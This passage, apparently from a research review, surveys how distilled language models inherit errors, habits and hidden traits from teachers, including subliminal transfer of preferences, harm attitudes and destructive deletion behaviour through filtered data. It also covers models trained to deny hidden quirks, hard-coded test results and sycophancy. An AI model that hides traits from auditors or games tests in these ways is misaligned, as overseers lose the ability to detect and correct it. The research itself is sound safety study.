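| Questions | Student | Answers only | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
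| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Right steps beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons by Bhambri and colleagues, though they emphasize that wrong steps sometimes won. Training on answers alone beat training with right steps in five of the seven. On most of these tasks, the rationale added little because the student could learn the link from question to answer without it. Wrong steps did little harm because the student hardly used the steps.

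The students' own steps fit this only in part. Right steps led to right answers on only 28% of test questions. But on CoTemp QA, the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on irrelevant facts still quoted the right fact 74% of the time, compared with 79% after training on right facts. A student seems unlikely to learn this from data in which the quoted fact was always wrong, so the score may give credit for partial matches. The researchers also conclude that the correctness of steps and answers is independent, but their statistical test only failed to find a link.

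### Habits that students copy

Students that ignore errors in a rationale may still copy the way it is written. When Li and colleagues shuffled the steps in the rationales, more than 92% of the student's responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. On AIME, its responses grew from about 13,000 to 18,000 tokens, while accuracy fell from 40.0% to 23.3%.

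In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits identify a teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five teachers: two Llama models, two Mistral models and one Gemma model. They then reduced the text to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the sequences typical of each teacher and used it to predict each student's teacher from the student's text.

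In the paper's table of results, the classifier was right between 51% and 71% of the time on seven datasets of summaries, question answering and general instructions, compared with 20% for guessing. (Figures for some datasets are somewhat different in the running text.) Since the students differed only in their teachers' text, this is good evidence of inheritance in the strict sense. But the inherited habits are not purely grammatical, because a classifier that used short word sequences did nearly as well, and slightly better on general instructions. Two more obvious methods failed. Students' texts did not reliably resemble their own teacher's more than another's, and teachers did not reliably assign higher probability to their own students' text.

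Larger students also pick up a teacher's style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares word counts and finds that a distilled model's use of logical connectors and human-sounding expressions closely resembles that of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The comparison includes only one teacher, so it is weaker evidence of inheritance.

### Long rationales that lead nowhere

Copying the form of a teacher's reasoning can make a student worse if the student cannot do the reasoning itself. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that small distilled models often repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they run out of space, without giving an answer. They call this "formalistic long-time thinking". One model asked to translate a greeting kept writing "Wait" and "Alternatively" and proposing new versions.

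Another group trained four students with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Sky-T1, a set of rationales written by QwQ that came from the same project as Li and colleagues' study. Long rationales from QwQ had raised the scores of the 32-billion-parameter student, but training on Sky-T1 lowered every nonzero score of the small students. On the MATH benchmark, the smallest Llama fell from 33.0% to 19.0% and the largest from 47.0% to 44.0%. The largest Llama's score for following instructions in English fell from 76.2% to 31.6%.

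The same students improved on nearly every test when they trained on rationales that Yin and colleagues had built step by step with larger, ordinary language models, so small students can learn from rationales. The researchers describe the excessive reconsidering as an inherited bias, but their two datasets differed in more than the teacher.

Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that longer rationales help some students and hurt others. When the teacher used its thinking mode, which produces much longer rationales, the 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 42.8% to 46.5%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 26.5% to 20.9%.

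### One word that sets off reasoning

A stylistic habit learned from training data can also help a student a great deal. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public. They fixed the first two tokens of each response, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", and the model continued from there. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The word therefore led the model to reason its way to more correct answers, as well as to write text that looked like reasoning.

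"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic rationales in a late stage of Olmo's training. To test whether this frequency gave the word its effect on scores, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training stage. When the opening word was "Chicken", the model trained on the original sample scored 2.4% and in one case invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited sample scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". Both runs used the same starting model, data order and random seed, so the edit must have caused the difference.

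Other openings led to responses that only looked like reasoning. When responses began with "Problem", the model's internal activity moved closer to its activity on training texts about reasoning, but the model scored 6.3%. In one such response, it restated the task and listed steps under the heading "Fine-grained rationale" without calculating anything.

The study shows that a stock phrase unrelated to the problem can determine whether a model uses an ability it has. If distillation data always paired a stock phrase with a particular method, a student could learn that link too, whether or not the method suited the question. The study did not compare teachers, so it does not show that students inherit shortcuts from a particular one.

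### Students that already know the material

One objection is that these students had learned mathematics before distillation. A student that knows 1 + 1 = 2 can ignore a line containing 1 + 1 = 3. A weaker student, or one facing an unfamiliar task, might have to learn the content from the rationales and would then learn the errors too.

Some of Li and colleagues' results support the first part of this objection. On a set of olympiad problems, training students on long rationales helped about as much as letting the untrained students try each problem between 2 and 16 times and keeping the best attempt. So the students could already reach many of the right answers before training. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from training on correct rationales.

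Evidence is mixed on whether errors hurt weaker students more. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the weakest student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, kept 97% of its gain when the answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept only 79%, or 95% with the other loss function. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, Qwen3-1.7B could hardly answer the search queries after training on answers alone. On those queries, it scored 6 points higher after training with right steps than with wrong ones.

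Training models from scratch removes prior knowledge altogether. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did this with models of 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and a program can check every step of the rationale. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

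| Training rationales | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Models trained on rationales from other problems solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, apparently without help from the rationales they wrote. They still got 82 to 96% right with five to seven operations, but their accuracy fell to 30% at eleven and 20% at fifteen. They did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%, only on problems longer than any in training. Light shuffling did no harm, even though none of the resulting rationales passed the check. A model without prior knowledge can therefore learn from rationales with some damage, but on hard problems it needs rationales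 that mostly fit the question.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping group of researchers, reported a different result. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes, using records of a search algorithm as rationales. Models trained on mazes paired with records from other mazes did about as well as models trained with the right records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

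The form of the answer may explain the difference. The answer to a maze is a path, so the model can work it out one move at a time while writing it. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, so the model has to do the intermediate work in the rationale. If this explanation is right, wrong content does the most harm when a short answer depends on many steps, as in most mathematics and logic questions.

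The proportion of bad rationales may matter too. *Position* (2025), an essay that reproduces the maze results, reports that accuracy was high when the training records were all correct or all swapped, but dipped when the two were mixed. A model can learn to ignore rationales that are always irrelevant, but it has more trouble ignoring rationales that are only sometimes wrong, and ordinary distillation data mixes right and wrong ones. Yu and colleagues saw no such dip in a pretrained student. Adding 2,560 wrong rationales to 512 right ones raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 20.4% to 26.4%, although this also gave it six times as much text to learn from.

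## Traits that pass through data showing no sign of them

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from text in which a reader finds no sign of it, unlike the random digits, shuffled steps and stock phrases in the rationales above, which a reader could have spotted. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. For example, the teacher that prefers cats, described earlier, can pass that preference to a copy of the same model through filtered lists of numbers.

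Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but with the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, asking 50 differently worded questions 100 times each. The share of answers naming cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%.

### Why a shared starting point matters

These traits transfer mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fits this pattern because the two models share an initialization, as Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Cloud and colleagues also showed mathematically that one should expect transfer when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student.

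The core of the argument is short. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any input, this changes the outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the response of each output to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to match the teacher's outputs therefore starts with an error of $J\Delta$. One small training step on the squared error changes its weights by

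$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student moves toward the teacher whenever the teacher's fine-tuning changed its output on that input at all, whether the input is about animals or numbers. If $\Delta$ was itself a training step toward talking about cats, the student's step also goes some way toward talking about cats. A student with other starting weights has a different $J$, and nothing makes its step line up with $\Delta$.

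The argument covers one small step and a student that matches outputs directly, so it does not predict how strong the effect will be after long training on sampled text. It also does not cover the experiment with the cat-loving teacher, whose preference came from a system prompt. The prompt changes no weights, so that teacher has exactly the student's weights and $\Delta$ is zero.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer an argument for that case. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's system prompt, and ask how well the original model would predict the teacher's text under some other prompt $s$. The expected loss is

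$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first term, the teacher's own uncertainty, is the same for every $s$. The second term is zero only if $s$ gives the same probabilities as $s^*$. With enough text, the prompt that produced the number lists is therefore the one that predicts them best.

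Hu and colleagues turned this into a search method called SALVE. It trains a string of artificial tokens to act as the system prompt, has the model put that string into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. For number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. SALVE also recovered the animal from the number lists of Llama models whose students had barely changed, so those lists contained information that the students had not learned.

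### What the student learns

One explanation concerns the training method. In LoRA, the add-on to a fixed weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and measured how often the student named the animal, in percent:

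| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning peaks at a middle LoRA rank, which differs by animal, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depends on context. The rank-32 student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", but in 12.9% with an empty one. Switching off the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

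A steering vector is a list of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the average shift in internal activity that the system prompt caused in the teacher with the average shift that training caused in the student. The two pointed in similar directions, while a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher showed little such alignment.

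They then removed the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, and the student trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference for cats. When they instead dropped the prompt and added the shift, the student acquired the preference. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new behaviour, so a single vector accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

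This also helps explain which traits pass. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the traits that the vector could produce in an untrained model (a correlation of 0.75). Because models represent concepts differently, a vector from one model is little help in predicting another's numbers. Adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

The two explanations are largely compatible, since one concerns when the effect occurs and the other concerns what the student learns. Neither group saw transfer when it trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA weights was enough to produce most of the effect, which is roughly what we would expect if the student had learned a steering vector.

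Studies disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found that it needs an optimizer that scales each weight's changes separately, such as Adam, because a few weights with very large gradients otherwise dominate. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does no such scaling, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same settings.

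Later work suggests that both conditions are too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer when all weights were trained with SGD, but none with a version of Adam at any of eight learning rates. It also cites two groups that got transfer while training all weights, one by using far more data and the other by using a steering vector to give the teacher its bias. Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect by training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers, without LoRA. This worked even for Llama models that had previously shown almost no effect.

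The learning rate may explain part of the pattern in the table. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate for their experiments, whereas *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tunes it for each LoRA rank because the best learning rate depends on the rank. LoRA makes subliminal learning easier to produce in these experiments, but it would be an overstatement to call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

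### From number lists to worked solutions

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems and Python code, as well as on lists of random numbers, which few people use as training data. They gave teachers preferences for animals, cities or colours and measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each possible answer. Preferences passed through the solutions and the code, but often shifted to something related to the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of all 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. A test for only the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what a student has learned.

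These gains are relative, so an unlikely answer can become much more likely and still be unlikely. Prasanna and colleagues found that olympiad solutions alone passed on too little of an animal preference for their purposes, so they made 60% of the training text ordinary chat. Although the teacher and student came from different families, Qwen and Llama, the student trained on this mix named the animal 34% of the time. Broad chat data can apparently carry a simple preference between unrelated models, and neither the shared starting point nor a model-specific vector explains this.

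### Science answers from teachers with different attitudes to harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) came closest to ordinary distillation of reasoning. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept the risk of harm and another to avoid it, using 22 scenarios in which the model must choose between its task and someone's safety. On ManagerBench, a separate test of such choices, the first copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%, while their scores on general knowledge and science stayed almost the same.

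The biased teacher, the control teacher and the original model then wrote step-by-step answers to science and other technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so the training sets had the same questions and only correct answers.

The teachers' attitudes toward harm still transferred to the students. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31.0% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. This gap of about 28 points is close to the 31 points between the teachers themselves. After training on the original model's answers, the student avoided harm in 45.6% of cases, so the two teachers shifted it in opposite directions. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the gap was 23 points.

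The students inherited a fairly narrow trait. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were also more cautious when only property was at risk, so they had not simply become better at protecting people. Their willingness to comply with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The effect was weaker with Mistral-Small as the teacher, and Granite hardly showed it. The significance tests compare the trained students' answers case by case, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

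To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the places where the other teacher would have chosen a different next token after the same text. These made up about 2% of the tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". The researchers left them out of the training loss and compared the result with leaving out equally many random tokens. The table gives the share of cases in which the student avoided harm, in percent:

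| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

So a few word choices account for a good part of the attitude, but a gap remains in both students. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased the answers, ranging from about 4 points in one pairing of paraphraser and student to more than 26 in another. Later training on human safety preferences made students more cautious overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the original model.

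This may be a different phenomenon from the one in the number lists. The students had different base models from their teachers, so the trait probably passed through something that different models interpret alike, such as a slightly bolder or more careful tone. Tang and Yen show that the questions and the correctness of the answers were not responsible, but a careful reader who compared the two sets of answers might still find a difference.

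### A visible difference that does not carry the trait

Two teachers' texts can differ in an obvious but irrelevant way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts. This copy then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "clear" or "drop", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

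They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could delete, archive or flag something for review. They also trained students of two control teachers. One control teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and the other had learned the deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In the one-step test, the student wrote a single plan. In the other test, it could investigate before it acted. The figures are percentages:

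| Student's teacher | Destructive choice first, one step | Destructive choice first, several steps | Ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Deletion | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The one-step test alone would have been misleading, since even a student of the harmless teacher became much more destructive. Dang and colleagues explain that all the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. When students could investigate, this side effect nearly vanished, but the deletion teacher's effect remained. That effect varied widely between training runs, with three runs giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the one-step test.

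A classifier that only counted words could perfectly separate the deletion teacher's filtered plans from the untrained model's. It relied mostly on format, since the teacher's plans had about 9 to 14 words and opened with a command, while the untrained model's had about 65 words. The control teachers wrote in the same style, and their students stayed close to the untrained model in the several-step test, so the style cannot be what made the deletion teacher's student destructive. Someone auditing the data might well have concluded that the style carried the bias.

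Comparing the deletion teacher with the reversible-action teacher removes the difference in format. Classifiers could still tell the two apart well, though not perfectly, from phrasing or choice of tools. The visible difference is again a poor explanation, because the deletion teacher's surviving plans used slightly less consequential tools, and a student that copied them would have become more careful.

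The filtering itself may have passed some information to the students. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans in the three runs but almost none of the control teachers', so the students trained on different amounts of text about different tasks. Even if every remaining plan was harmless, the pattern of missing plans could still have pointed to deletion. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most plans and the students still acquired the bias. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it.

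### Quirks that students report

More complicated behaviour can also pass to the student, at least to the extent that the student can describe it. Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which had a hidden quirk and had been further trained to deny it. They distilled each one into the original Llama by training it to match the teacher's probabilities on answers to ordinary chat questions. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their quirks 22% of the time on average, and the students 65%. The students' figure is the highest from any point in training, which favours them, but the researchers checked that the conclusion does not depend on this.

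Some answers displayed the quirk, so Prasanna and colleagues removed them in a separate experiment that trained on text alone, and confessions hardly changed. One quirk, becoming steadily peppier over a conversation, cannot appear in a single answer, yet its student described it more than 80% of the time. A student with a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, confessed in only 18% of cases on average.

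A control teacher without any quirk led to almost no matching confessions for 12 of the 14 quirks, so distillation does not usually make students invent confessions. But a student may confess to a quirk, such as becoming more peppy, without showing it in its behaviour.

### What tests and formats can do

Tests for artifacts look for features that predict a label in the dataset, but these data have no label for the trait, since no number list has "likes cats" as its answer. Researchers can instead train a classifier to tell a biased teacher's text from a control teacher's, but a positive result may mean little, as Dang and colleagues' perfect classifier shows. To identify a feature that carries the trait, researchers have to remove the suspected feature and train another student, as Tang and Yen did.

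SALVE goes further, because it can name a trait before anyone trains a student, but it was much less reliable when a steering vector rather than a prompt had biased the teacher. Other methods estimate which parts of the training data influenced a behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that these methods do not reliably filter out the trait. Training on the tokens they rated least influential sometimes transferred as much of it as training on a random selection.

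Required formats alone offer little protection. A list of three-digit numbers is a stricter format than any skeleton, program or query plan, and it still carried a preference. Each number can hold up to about 10 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten numbers could hold a million bits, far more than it takes to name an animal. A format would help only if it removed the teacher's choices. If each problem had just one permitted solution text, two teachers that solved it would write the same thing, and their datasets could differ only in which problems they included. Real programs leave many choices open, such as variable names and the order of steps, and Zhao and Zhong's Python code carried preferences.

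Changing the training helped more in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments. Repeating 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of using 16,000 examples once, cut the animal preference from 34% to 2% without hurting performance in mathematics. Having the student paraphrase the teacher's answers cut the preference to 5%, but accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 77% to 53%. They tried this only with animal preferences, so it may not work for other traits.

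### Whether a reasoning shortcut can pass this way

None of these studies shows a reasoning shortcut passing through text that gives no sign of it. The nearest case comes from Hu and colleagues, who studied sycophancy, measured by how much a model's answers to factual questions change when the user states a belief. Sycophancy resembles a shortcut because the model uses a cue in the question in place of the facts. They used a model with a sycophantic system prompt to select, from 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse responses, the 25,000 whose better response the prompt favoured most. All five students trained on these pairs, including four unrelated to the selecting model, became more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs. But people and models had already written the responses, so the bias came from the selection, not from a teacher's reasoning.

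The quirks that Prasanna and colleagues studied include a clear shortcut, writing programs that hard-code the expected test results. However, the researchers measured whether students admitted to doing this, but not whether they did it.

A shortcut also differs from a preference because it depends on a cue. Dang and colleagues tested a similar case, a teacher that had learned to delete mainly when a certain phrase appeared. Its students did not inherit this behaviour. The teacher had seen deletion in only half of its training examples, so its bias may have been too weak to pass to students. Prasanna and colleagues cite other work in which behaviour tied to a hidden trigger did pass, even when the teacher and student came from different model families.

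Blank and colleagues' results suggest why a shortcut might be harder to transmit than a general preference. The same vector is added for every question, which suits a general leaning toward cats or toward "no". But a rule such as "answer 'no' if the question contains 'only'" needs a different effect on different questions. Later layers of the model could still turn a constant shift into a conditional one, so the results don't rule out transmitting a shortcut this way.

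Researchers could test whether a reasoning shortcut passes through such data by using one teacher that relies on the word "only" to answer yes-or-no questions and a control teacher that does not. Both would write solutions to arithmetic problems that never contain the word, and the researchers would keep the problems that both solved. A separate student would train on each teacher's solutions, then answer yes-or-no questions in which "only" no longer predicts the answer. If just the first teacher's student relied on the word, the shortcut would have passed through data showing no sign of it.
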